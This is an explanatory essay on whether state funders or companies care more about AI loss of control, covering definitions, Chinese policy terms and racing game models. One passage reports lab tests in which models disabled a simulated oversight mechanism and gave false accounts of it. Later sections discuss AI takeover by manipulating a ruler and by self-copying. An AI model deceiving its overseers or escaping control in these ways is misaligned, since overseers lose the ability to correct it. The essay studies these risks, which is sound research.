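# Do State Funders Care More or Less About AI Loss of Control Than Companies?

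## What is a state funder, and what does caring about loss of control mean?

Governments and private companies both fund advanced AI development, and people disagree about which worries more about AI escaping human control. One view is that rulers, especially authoritarian ones, value obedience and will not fund a machine that might stop obeying. The opposing view is that states need to beat rivals and keep secrets, so they will take risks that a company would not.

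Companies currently build most general-purpose AI models, funded mainly by investors and customers. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. "Frontier AI" means the most capable of these models at a given time. Training them is expensive, and some people expect governments to pay for more of it. Whether that would make anyone safer depends partly on what governments care about. Officials use the word "control" to mean several different things.

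### Loss of control

The International AI Safety Report is a regular review of the science, written with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. In its latest edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that threatens a user does not meet this definition if its developer can still switch it off and retrain it. Experts disagree about whether loss of control in this sense will ever happen. Some think it could end in human extinction, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

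Bengio and colleagues separate what an AI system can do from what it tends to do. Its capabilities might include deceiving the people who check it, recognising when it is being tested, carrying out long plans and copying itself to new machines. Its propensity is its tendency to use such abilities against human intentions. That tendency can come from a person instructing the system to undermine control, but the more common worry is misalignment, where the system's behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still navigated skilfully to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong goal.

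Evidence of capability is easy to confuse with evidence of propensity. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. These tests are decent evidence of capability but weaker evidence of propensity, since the instruction did much to prompt the behaviour.

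The last factor is where people deploy the system, including how critical the setting is, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. Governments probably matter most here. A defence ministry that has never trained a model still decides whether to connect one to a weapon or a power grid.

All of this concerns active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines oversight. Bengio and colleagues distinguish it from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their control weakens even though no AI system resists them.

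### Whose control?

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, say that writers on the subject rarely define control before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come true anyway, such as the sun rising. Under this definition, anyone asking whether control has been lost must also ask who had it and at what level. In their example, a truck driver who steals the parcels is in control, but the delivery company is not.

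A government that uses perfectly obedient AI to track its opponents gains control, while the people it tracks lose some of theirs. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, this is not loss of control, because somebody is still in charge of the AI. One can find the outcome appalling and still consider it a different problem.

Several parties can also lose control at once, and to different degrees. Chin and colleagues give the example of the Titanic, whose captain lost the ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage and their schedule but still got to America. In their example involving states, a government's AI border monitoring makes too many errors, so the government sends troops to fill the gap. The neighbouring state reads this as aggression, and both may end up in a conflict that neither wanted, even though no AI system has gained control of anything.

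Under so wide a definition, loss of control has existed for a long time, as Chin and colleagues accept. Every government and company has lost control of something, so for comparing the two, the narrower definition works better as a description of the event to avoid. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds the question of whose control an official is promising, and over what.

### Three things officials call control

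When officials talk about "control", they may mean human control over AI, which is the subject here. They may also mean political control, which is a government's hold over information, organisations and officials, or command and control, which is how military leaders direct their forces and can stop them.

China's content rules show how different political control over AI can be from human control over it. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that a national standard tells providers to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". Providers must also test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. A model that passes this kind of content test could still evade its operators when running as an agent with access to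 servers, and operators might be able to stop a model at any moment even if it talks freely about banned subjects. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) describes the Communist Party's information control as embedded in Chinese models, but that finding is about censorship and doesn't establish how well anyone could restrain those models.

There is a similar ambiguity in Washington. Ryan and colleagues write that President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of advanced systems to report safety test results. The second Trump administration revoked that framework in 2025, called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute. In their reading, official "AI safety" in the United States came to mean ideological neutrality and strategic advantage.

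Command and control overlaps with human control over AI when a commander must be able to halt an autonomous weapon. It also covers problems unrelated to AI, such as jammed radios and disobedient officers. A government could lose political control even while military command and control stayed intact, for example if a general staged a coup with drones that followed every order.

### The Chinese word *kekong*

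Much of the evidence on China depends on the meaning of the word *kekong* (可控), which is usually translated "controllable" and has at least three senses. Chinese policy has called for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" since 2017.

- Obedient to humans. In China Daily, the cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing explains a principle in a national framework as keeping AI controllable, guarding against runaway risks to human survival and keeping AI firmly under human control.
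- Politically safe. Ryan and colleagues find the slogan alongside rules that tie AI to "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites subversion.
- Free of foreign dependence. Brookings reports that Xi Jinping, China's leader, argued for adopting foreign technology only where it is "controllable".

Two of these senses can appear in one speech. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the state news agency's account of a meeting of top leaders, reports that Xi called for an "autonomously controllable" (*zizhu kekong*) base of hardware and software, and later for ensuring the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". An editor's note in DigiChina's *Forum* on that meeting explains that the hardware phrase clearly means independence from foreign suppliers. A search for "controllable" in Chinese documents will therefore return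 many results about chips. The same note warns that the Chinese word for "safe" can also mean "secure".

For years, the less reassuring readings of the slogan were the better ones. Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, judged that when senior leaders used it, the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI, not the technical safety of the systems. In a July 2026 speech, however, Xi used a different word, *shikong* (失控), "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubts that it shows concern about alignment as safety researchers understand the term.

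Even *shikong* (loss of control) has no established definition in Chinese writing about AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. Its author, the military law scholar Li Qiang, proposed that loss of control occurs when an AI system fails to operate according to human-intended objectives, or when humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. This is close to the international definition but looser, because it does not require that control be hard to regain, so an ordinary malfunction could qualify.

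Analysts disagree about how much the vocabularies have merged. China Media Project (2025), a group that studies Chinese political language, disputes that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging. It names Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment among those who see international concerns entering the Chinese term. Both positions have some merit. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern over loss of control within a Chinese framework that keeps the party's focus on information content.

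### The state as funder

A state funder is a government body that pays for AI development in one of five roles. A single government can hold all five at once.

| Role | What the state does | Power over safety |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buys AI systems or services | Can write safety terms into the contract or refuse delivery, and can just as well insist that the company remove restrictions |
| Investor | Takes a stake in a company | Can vote and ask for information, though a small stake rarely stops a product |
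| Grant-maker | Pays for research or computing | Chooses the topics and can require testing, until the grant runs out |
| Guarantor | Promises to cover loans or losses | Can set conditions before signing; afterwards the company has less to lose from a gamble |
| Owner | Runs the laboratory or holds most of the company | Can appoint the managers and order a halt, but may have no independent body checking its own decisions |

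A state can fund something without controlling it. Li Qiang's glossary borrows two tests from international law for when a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires that the state organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as finance, train or equip it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the actions in question. Li suggests applying both tests to AI systems by analogy. A government that only provides money would meet neither test, and a minority investor or grant-maker is often in roughly that position.

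A government can also make law, which a private investor cannot, so its spending is only partial evidence of how much it cares about loss of control. Xi treated spending and law separately in his 2025 speech to the Politburo. According to Xinhua's account, he included government procurement and fiscal policy among the ways to support AI's growth, and addressed its risks through laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Nothing in the account makes the funding conditional on caution.

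Within a state, the people who fund AI and the people who worry about losing control of it also often work in different institutions. National leaders think about rivals and staying in power. Militaries need weapons that work and arrive on time. Regulators get blamed for accidents, legislatures control the budget, and safety institutes can test a model but often cannot block it. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, write in DigiChina that China's regulations, for example, dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, while its standards bodies and national security experts increasingly discussed advanced risks, including existential ones.

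It follows that a worried agency is not a worried state. The UK's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, yet Bengio and colleagues state that their text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Governments also change their minds. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which China's leaders use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically vulnerable and reassert control when they feel strong. (Companies are not single actors either. A safety team and a sales team can want opposite things.)

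### What counts as caring

Caring about loss of control could mean believing it is likely, thinking it would be terrible, or being willing to give up money, time or advantage to prevent it. Outsiders can observe only these sacrifices with any confidence, so they are better evidence than speeches. The same four grades of evidence, from weak to strong, apply to governments and companies.

1. Statements. These cost almost nothing and can serve other ends. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from a US nonprofit that works on AI risk, cites Xi's July 2026 address. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina, points to another motive for such language: a country that seeks global leadership on AI has to engage with the concerns of audiences abroad. Statements still show which ideas have reached the top, and officials further down act on them.
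2. Binding rules. A rule costs more than a speech, because somebody has to comply and somebody has to enforce it. But its subject matters, and so does its lifespan. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed controls on Anthropic's latest products, and by early July it had removed them, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. The stated reason was the products' hacking capabilities. So this was a binding rule about a dangerous capability, and poor evidence of concern about AI escaping control.
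3. Money spent. Spending on alignment research, testing and means of shutting systems down is harder to fake. The useful figure is its size next to what the same actor spends on making AI more capable.
4. Delay or advantage given up. The strongest evidence is an actor that has a useful system, could deploy it, and holds back because it cannot be sure of controlling it. For a company the price is revenue and perhaps its place in the market. For a state it may be a military edge.

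A high grade counts only if the action addresses loss of control over AI. China's censorship system has binding rules and a great deal of money behind it, but it doesn't count, because it is strong evidence only that the party cares about political control. The reasons for delays need checking too. A programme can run late because it lacks chips or budget, and officials may present the delay as caution.

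Secrecy, by contrast, can make a state funder seem less concerned than it is, because a military that cancelled a system it could not trust might never tell anyone. Even an actor that meets every grade of concern may still take the risk. A government, for example, can sincerely fear losing control of an AI system and build it anyway if it is more afraid that a rival will build it first.

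## When would a government accept more risk than a company?

A government accepts more risk than a company when its losses from a rival's victory, relative to its losses from AI escaping control, would be greater than the company's. Governments stand to lose a great deal either way, so fairly small changes in the assumptions can reverse the comparison. Researchers have modeled this choice formally since at least 2013. Their models can't measure how much a real government fears either outcome, but they show which quantities matter.

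### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

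If another team succeeds, a team's payoff is $1-e$, where $e$ is its "enmity". A team with $e=0$ doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with $e=1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and a small $\mu$ means that cutting corners matters more than skill. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But with $n$ teams it would have won one time in $n$ anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by $\varepsilon$. Gain and loss balance at

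$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at total safety if that number is above 1. With $\mu=1$ and two teams at full enmity, each chooses $s=0.5$ and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, both choose total safety and the risk disappears. (Adding teams doesn't always hurt. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, more teams can lower the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.)

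More surprisingly, the risk can rise as teams learn more about capabilities. For two teams at full enmity with $\mu=2$, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, a third if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if everything is public. When capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

That is an argument for governments to spy on each other less only if every team chooses its safety level once and cannot change it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. AI programmes run for years and rivals do adjust, so the assumption that they can change speed seems closer to the truth.

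### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not measured. An actor can go slowly or fast. Going fast raises its chance of beating a rival from $q_0=0.4$ to $q_1=0.6$ and its chance of losing control from $p_0=0.02$ to $p_1=0.07$. Winning is worth $W=100$. The actor loses $E$ (the rival-win cost) if a rival wins, and $D$ if it loses control.

As long as the actor keeps control, the race is worth $V=qW-(1-q)E$ to it on average. With the risk included, its expected payoff is $(1-p)V-pD$. Going fast therefore pays if

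$$D < \frac{(1-p_1)V_1-(1-p_0)V_0}{p_1-p_0}$$

For a company with $E=20$, $V$ is 28 if it goes slowly and 52 if it goes fast. The numerator is $0.93\times52-0.98\times28=20.92$, and dividing by 0.05 gives a threshold of about 418. The company goes fast if the harm it would suffer from loss of control is below that threshold.

| Actor | $E$ | $D$ | $p_1$ it believes | Threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
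| Company that bears only part of the damage | 20 | 150 | 0.07 | 418 | Fast |
| Company whose leaders count all of it | 20 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 418 | Slow |
| State with a moderate rival | 100 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 764 | Slow |
| State with a bitter rival | 300 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 1,628 | Fast |
| State with a moderate rival and a low estimate of the risk | 100 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 3,900 | Fast |

All three states think loss of control would be equally terrible, but two of them go fast anyway. A leader's speech about how bad it would be is at most evidence about $D$, and $D$ alone doesn't determine what the government will do.

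The last row is perhaps the most worrying. This state has the same values as the one that goes slowly, but it believes speed adds one percentage point of risk instead of five, which raises its threshold from 764 to 3,900. An official who wants a programme to go ahead therefore only has to persuade the leadership that losing control is unlikely, not that it would be tolerable.

In Armstrong and colleagues' units, enmity in this example is the gap between winning and losing to the rival, divided by the gap between winning and disaster, or $(W+E)/(W+D)$. With $p_1$ at 0.07, going fast is the better choice when enmity is above about 0.23. Enmity is 0.36 for the state with the bitter rival and 0.48 for the company that bears only part of the damage. The company barely minds losing, but it still races because a disaster would harm it so little.

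### When safety gains go into speed

Making AI development safer can increase the risk to everyone. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) call this risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states decide whether to use a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it. If they have been avoiding the riskiest versions, making those versions safer can tempt the states to use them.

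The same thing happens in the worked example. The state with a moderate rival goes slowly and runs a 2% risk. If researchers make fast development safer, lowering $p_1$ from 0.07 to 0.05, the state's threshold rises to about 1,290. It then switches to going fast, and its risk rises to 5%. For an actor that was already going fast, the same discovery lowers the risk. So a government that spends more on safety research will not always run less risk.

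A state's position in the race also matters. Stafford and colleagues find that a state that is behind mostly holds back if it is weak or only moderately hostile, but cuts corners if it is hostile and close enough to have a chance of winning. In the second case, the shared risk falls when the trailing state catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports something similar in people: participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and their attitudes to risk alone did not explain this. However, they were playing a simplified game, without a country's security at stake.

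### What sets the two costs

A company's $D$ is low largely because limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they invested. A company worth 500 billion dollars loses the same 500 billion whether it does that much damage or a hundred times as much. Lawyers call an actor "judgment-proof" when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully, and expect it to take too little care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies would already be judgment-proof at about 20 billion dollars of damages, which is roughly what insurers could cover and far less than the damage from human extinction.

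A legislature could try to raise the company's $D$. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making developers liable regardless of fault, up to a cap, and insured, as in the nuclear power industry. A company can't pay more than it has, so its liability is already limited, which weakens the objection that a legal cap encourages recklessness. But liability doesn't deter a developer that would only have to pay after the world had ended. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) therefore argues for making developers set money aside before they deploy. In the worked example, a deposit would have to raise the company's $D$ from 150 to above 418 to change its choice.

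Even full liability might not be enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that compete for a commercial prize, each counting only its own share of the danger it adds. Racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses all human scientists, compared with 69 months under a common speed rule. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race and about 4% under the rule, though the 75% is a scenario input, not an estimate. Gan attributes roughly 65% of that difference to the contest for the prize and the rest to each lab ignoring the danger to the others. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%. Making companies pay for the damage would therefore remove only part of the pressure to race, because they also want to win.

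Investors can make a company more or less willing to take risks. A fund that owns shares in several AI companies loses little when one beats another, while a founder whose whole fortune is in one company loses a lot if it falls behind. Executives may also consider harm that their company would never have to pay for, since it could affect them and their families. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs companies only their future profits, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies counted any of the wider losses. Their paper followed calls for a slowdown from several AI company leaders in September 2026.

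A state has no limited liability and can't declare bankruptcy and leave its population and territory behind, so its $D$ should be much higher than a company's. But its leaders' incentives can differ from the state's. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a US administration also plays a domestic game over four-year terms, which can work against the country's long-term interest. Leaders with short terms have less reason to weigh harms that arrive after they leave, whether from loss of control or from a rival's win, so their choice depends on which they expect to face while in office. Rulers who expect to stay for decades have more reason to weigh both, and may also fear that AI would displace them.

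States and companies usually differ even more in how much they would lose if a rival won. A company that loses the race can sell itself, change its product or find a niche, and its engineers will get other jobs. A state that loses to an enemy might lose its independence. The stakes vary a lot between states, however. Canada would mind an American win much less than China would, so by this reasoning a Canadian state funder should be among the more cautious.

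### When a rival's accident harms everyone

If a rival loses control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything, everyone else suffers as well. So for the most powerful systems, the example so far is wrong to treat a rival's win as equally bad whether or not the rival keeps control.

Taken alone, this makes states less careful. Suppose a rival that wins has a 7% chance of losing control, in which case the actor would lose $D$ instead of $E$. The threshold for the state with a moderate rival rises from 764 to about 1,050, because winning would also prevent the rival's possible accident. A state that puts $D$ at 1,000 now goes fast. If the state thinks the rival's chance of losing control is about 23%, $D$ no longer affects its decision. Above that point, the more the state fears loss of control, the more reason it has to race. *Strategic Preemption Under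 Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a similar result, in which the expected loss from catastrophe cancels out because it is the same for leader and follower.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a simple example in which the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so if it puts its own survival first, it will build.

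Katzke and Futerman still think racing is a mistake, even on the racers' own premises. A race makes sense only if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage. But a machine that could defeat every army would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped. Gaining that advantage probably also requires extremely rapid progress, because slower progress would let rivals keep up or intervene, and the faster the progress, the less time there is to develop methods of control. In the worked example, whatever raises $E$ to 300 would then also raise $p_1$. If $p_1$ were 0.11 instead of 0.07, the state with the bitter rival would go slowly again.

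They also disagree about which game the two states are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes racing, describes the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best to race whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other will. In their table of payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even quite poor verification could be good enough.

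They chose those payoffs to illustrate the idea, however. Roussel and colleagues derive theirs from a model in which racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and pausing carries none. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, their formulas give three ranges:

- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
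- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if the other does. This is the trust dilemma.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. So Katzke and Futerman are right about only some states, depending on how bad each state thinks loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are becoming more afraid, but their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 executive order, which the next administration revoked. The trend therefore looks much less steady than they suggest.

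Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more pessimistic about restraint by agreement. They expect treaties to fail without the threat of force, partly because militaries want the capabilities that a pause would forbid. They also warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind, and they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". For comparison, they report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

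Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to restrain states. They argue that a rival's project is dangerous whether it succeeds or escapes control, so states will use espionage, cyberattacks or, in the extreme, missiles against data centres to stop it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. In the worked example, if the threat of sabotage cut the chance of winning by going fast from 0.6 to 0.5, even the state with the bitter rival would go slowly. Katzke and Futerman expect the same attacks but list them among the dangers of racing, since a limited strike could start a war. The disagreement is about whether states can threaten each other's data centres for years without a miscalculation, which game theory can't settle.

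An agreement to pause gets harder to keep over time. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the later a country cheats, the less time it needs to reach the frontier, and the more monitoring it takes to deter it. In one calibrated example, cooperation holds for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. A country that pauses alone with a six-month lead is worse off, because its rival catches up in about a year.

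### What the example leaves out

In the worked example, the actor makes one choice and its rival never responds. If both sides moved at the same speed, fast or slow, each would have about a 50% chance of winning. For two states with $E=100$, the possible gain from winning and loss from losing would then cancel out, leaving each with an expected loss of 20 if both go slowly and 70 if both go fast, even without counting harm from the other's accidents. The example doesn't show how both states would come to slow down.

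Going slowly is also not always safer. Gan separates the danger of creating a stronger system from the danger of having one in use. A slower programme spends more months exposed to the second danger, so delay helps only if researchers learn enough about safety in the meantime. None of this covers passive loss of control, which has no endpoint to race towards.

Finally, the example treats the state and the company as separate actors, but state funding links their incentives. A government that guarantees a company's losses lowers the company's $D$ further. If it also pays the company to beat a foreign rival, it passes on some of its own $E$. A company deciding with the hostile state's $E$ of 300 and its own $D$ of 150 would consider a rival's win worse than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider that degree of enmity. A government that owns the laboratory might instead decide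 using its full $D$ of 1,000, if the officials in charge count it.

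## Why might authoritarian rulers fear AI they cannot control?

An AI system that escaped human control would take power from whoever held it. In an authoritarian state, the ruler holds most of the power and often has no safe way to retire. Some people who worry about AI therefore expect such rulers to be cautious about funding it, for purely selfish reasons.

Max Tegmark is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that called in 2023 for a pause in the development of advanced AI. In a 2024 CNBC report, which Newsio republished as *China's AI balancing act*, he discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that can outsmart humans. He said that even if the United States didn't exist, the Chinese government would have reason not to build AGI, because it wants to stay in control.

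If he is right, restraint could start with domestic regulation rather than a treaty. Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*, a conference organiser's account of a panel that year, reports that he expects each government to first set safety standards for its own companies, as it did for medicines and aircraft. The two governments would then ask how to stop North Korea from building AGI, and push other countries into a moratorium until someone has solved the control problem. This is a stronger claim than the trust dilemma, because each state would hold back regardless of what the other did.

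### Musk's meeting in China

The best-known evidence that Chinese leaders fear AI they cannot control is a story Elon Musk told in July 2023. In an online discussion with two members of the US Congress, he said he had recently met China's senior leaders and warned them that a "digital superintelligence" could take over the country. Tangermann, in *Elon Musk Warns Chinese Leaders That AI Could Take Over the Country*, quotes him as saying "I think that did resonate". Mike Gallagher, one of the two members, was unconvinced and said the Chinese Communist Party would use AI as an instrument of totalitarian control.

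This is Musk's own account of a private conversation, and he was judging the response to his own warning. Tegmark's version is second-hand and more dramatic. He says that Musk got a very strong reaction, that some of the officials had never thought about the possibility, and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. CNBC asked China's foreign ministry and Tesla about the story, and the ministry did not immediately respond.

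The link between the meeting and the regulations is weak. China's internet regulator published its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and Musk's widely reported trip to Beijing began at the end of May. If the meeting took place on that trip, it can't have prompted the draft. The rules also dealt largely with content, which is a matter of political control. So the story is some evidence that a few officials heard the argument in 2023, but very little that they acted on it.

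### Is an autocracy easier to capture?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI could threaten a ruler without defeating an army. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, he points out that the danger to Roman emperors and Soviet premiers came from subordinates, who could overthrow them or turn them into puppets, and that none fell to a democratic revolution. An AI system that handles a ruler's information and decisions would be in a similar position to those subordinates. Harari argues that to take over a highly centralised state, it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual". In the United States, an AI that had learned to manipulate the president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. According to SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to the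 book, Harari considers dictators probably "the weakest spot in humanity’s anti-AI shield".

His argument is about takeover by persuasion, but a system that copied itself onto servers around the world wouldn't need to persuade anybody, and the Supreme Court would be no help against it. It also matters whether humans still carry out the captured ruler's orders, because some of them may notice that the orders have become strange.

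Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, reaches a similar conclusion from legal theory. Authoritarian states are good at making people comply, partly by threatening prison or worse and partly through loyalty to the nation or the party. An autonomous AI agent has no body to lock up and nothing to fear from a trial, and it can move or multiply quickly. Veitch argues that its loyalty would be simulated, so a regime could not rely on it as it does on a committed official's. He adds that a regime that bases its legitimacy on growth has to adopt AI to compete, but if the technology works as promised, it also creates more redundant and disaffected citizens.

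Veitch is right that a secret police force can't frighten software. A ruler needs an AI to behave loyally, including when nobody is watching, whether or not it has feelings about the party. But developers can retrain a model, restrict its access or switch it off, at least while they still control the computers it runs on. The difficulty for a ruler is that these are engineering methods, and the regime's long practice at intimidation helps only with the engineers. Veitch also thinks that democracies would fail to hold autonomous AI to account, so his argument gives every government a reason to worry.

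### Four things that have to be true

Being vulnerable to AI doesn't make a ruler cautious. For Tegmark's conclusion to follow, four premises have to hold:

1. The ruler believes that AI could really escape control.
2. The ruler expects the danger to come from the regime's own systems.
3. The ruler can restrain developers at home.
4. The ruler fears losing control more than a rival's lead.

Tegmark himself gives a reason to doubt that rulers believe in the danger. He calls the contest between the United States and China a "hopium war", fuelled by a "delusional hope that we can control AGI". A leader who shares that hope has no reason to hold back, however much he loves power. Xi's reference to loss of control in July 2026 suggests that the idea has at least reached China's top leadership. Rulers may be starting to believe in the danger, but it wasn't safe to assume in 2024 that they did.

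People who do believe in the danger often expect it to come from somebody else's AI. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, the same day he described warning the Chinese leadership. A ruler can reason the same way. Tegmark asked at Web Summit why the Chinese government would let "some Chinese AI company" build AGI and so lose control. The government might instead move the work into a state laboratory run by people it trusts. The ruler might then feel safer, but an AI's behaviour depends on how its developers train and test it, regardless of who owns the laboratory. Fear of losing control could therefore increase state funding for the most dangerous work.

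China looks strongest on restraining developers. It bans ChatGPT, and its own chatbots refuse to discuss topics that the party considers sensitive, so companies evidently follow orders. But a regulator would find it much harder to detect a more capable model trained in secret than to check a chatbot's politics by asking it questions. Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, who shared the stage with Tegmark, said that China was producing the best open-source model. Anyone can download such a model once it is released, so the government can punish the developer but can't recall every copy. A ruler may also hesitate to restrain the army's AI projects, since he depends on the army to stay in office.

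The selfish argument can end up favoring speed over caution, depending on its last premise. Suppose a ruler cares only about staying in power and faces the chances in the worked example. If he goes slowly, he has a 2% chance of losing control of the AI and, if he keeps control, a 60% chance of losing to a rival. If he goes fast, those chances are 7% and 40%. If either event would end his rule, he falls from power about 61% of the time by going slowly and 44% of the time by going fast. So he goes fast, and the more he wants to keep his position, the stronger his reason to do so.

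The result changes if he expects to survive a rival's win. Let $r$ be the chance that a rival's win would bring him down. Going fast is the better choice when

$$0.07 + 0.93\times0.4\,r < 0.02 + 0.98\times0.6\,r$$

which is true when $r$ is above about 23%. A ruler with nuclear weapons and a firm grip on the country might put $r$ well below that, and then Tegmark's argument works. But if he believes that superintelligence would let its owner disarm every other state, he will probably put it much higher. The belief that makes AI frightening enough to avoid also makes a rival's AI frightening.

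Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that she wouldn't count on China to limit its AI capabilities out of fear for party rule. She said people had made similar predictions about the internet, and all of them proved false. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while building a regulatory apparatus that limits what the technology may do at home. The party will probably approach AI as it did the internet, since it has already controlled one technology that was expected to bring it down. The party's success with the internet is weaker evidence that the approach will work for AI, because the internet had no goals of its own and carried messages between people whom the police could find.

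### Machines in place of soldiers and police

Rulers already struggle to control the people who serve them. Generals stage coups, soldiers refuse to fire on crowds and officials change sides. To reduce the danger, rulers split their armed forces into rivals that watch each other, create separate guards, and put relatives and loyalists in command. Political scientists call this coup-proofing. It tends to weaken the army, because loyal officers aren't always competent and rival forces don't cooperate well. A machine army that fought well and never turned on its ruler would appear to remove this trade-off between loyalty and military strength.

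Heather Roff's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, builds on a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In that theory, leaders survive by satisfying a "winning coalition", the group whose support keeps them in office. An autocrat has to reward the people who carry out repression with money, status or favours, and has to worry about them if they become dissatisfied. Autonomous weapons linked to systems that track people's movements and online activity wouldn't need those rewards. The ruler could then intimidate the coalition as well, instead of rewarding it.

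Roff considers the objection that a state is made of institutions full of people who want something in return for their support. She replies that nobody has yet seen a system of repression that didn't rely on humans, so past experience may be a poor guide. A reader's comment under the post suggests a nearer-term version, in which riot-control robots might still need remote operators, but a government could gather the operators in a few buildings and record everything they did. A handful of armed loyalists could then supervise a large number of unarmed staff, so the ruler would need far fewer loyal people.

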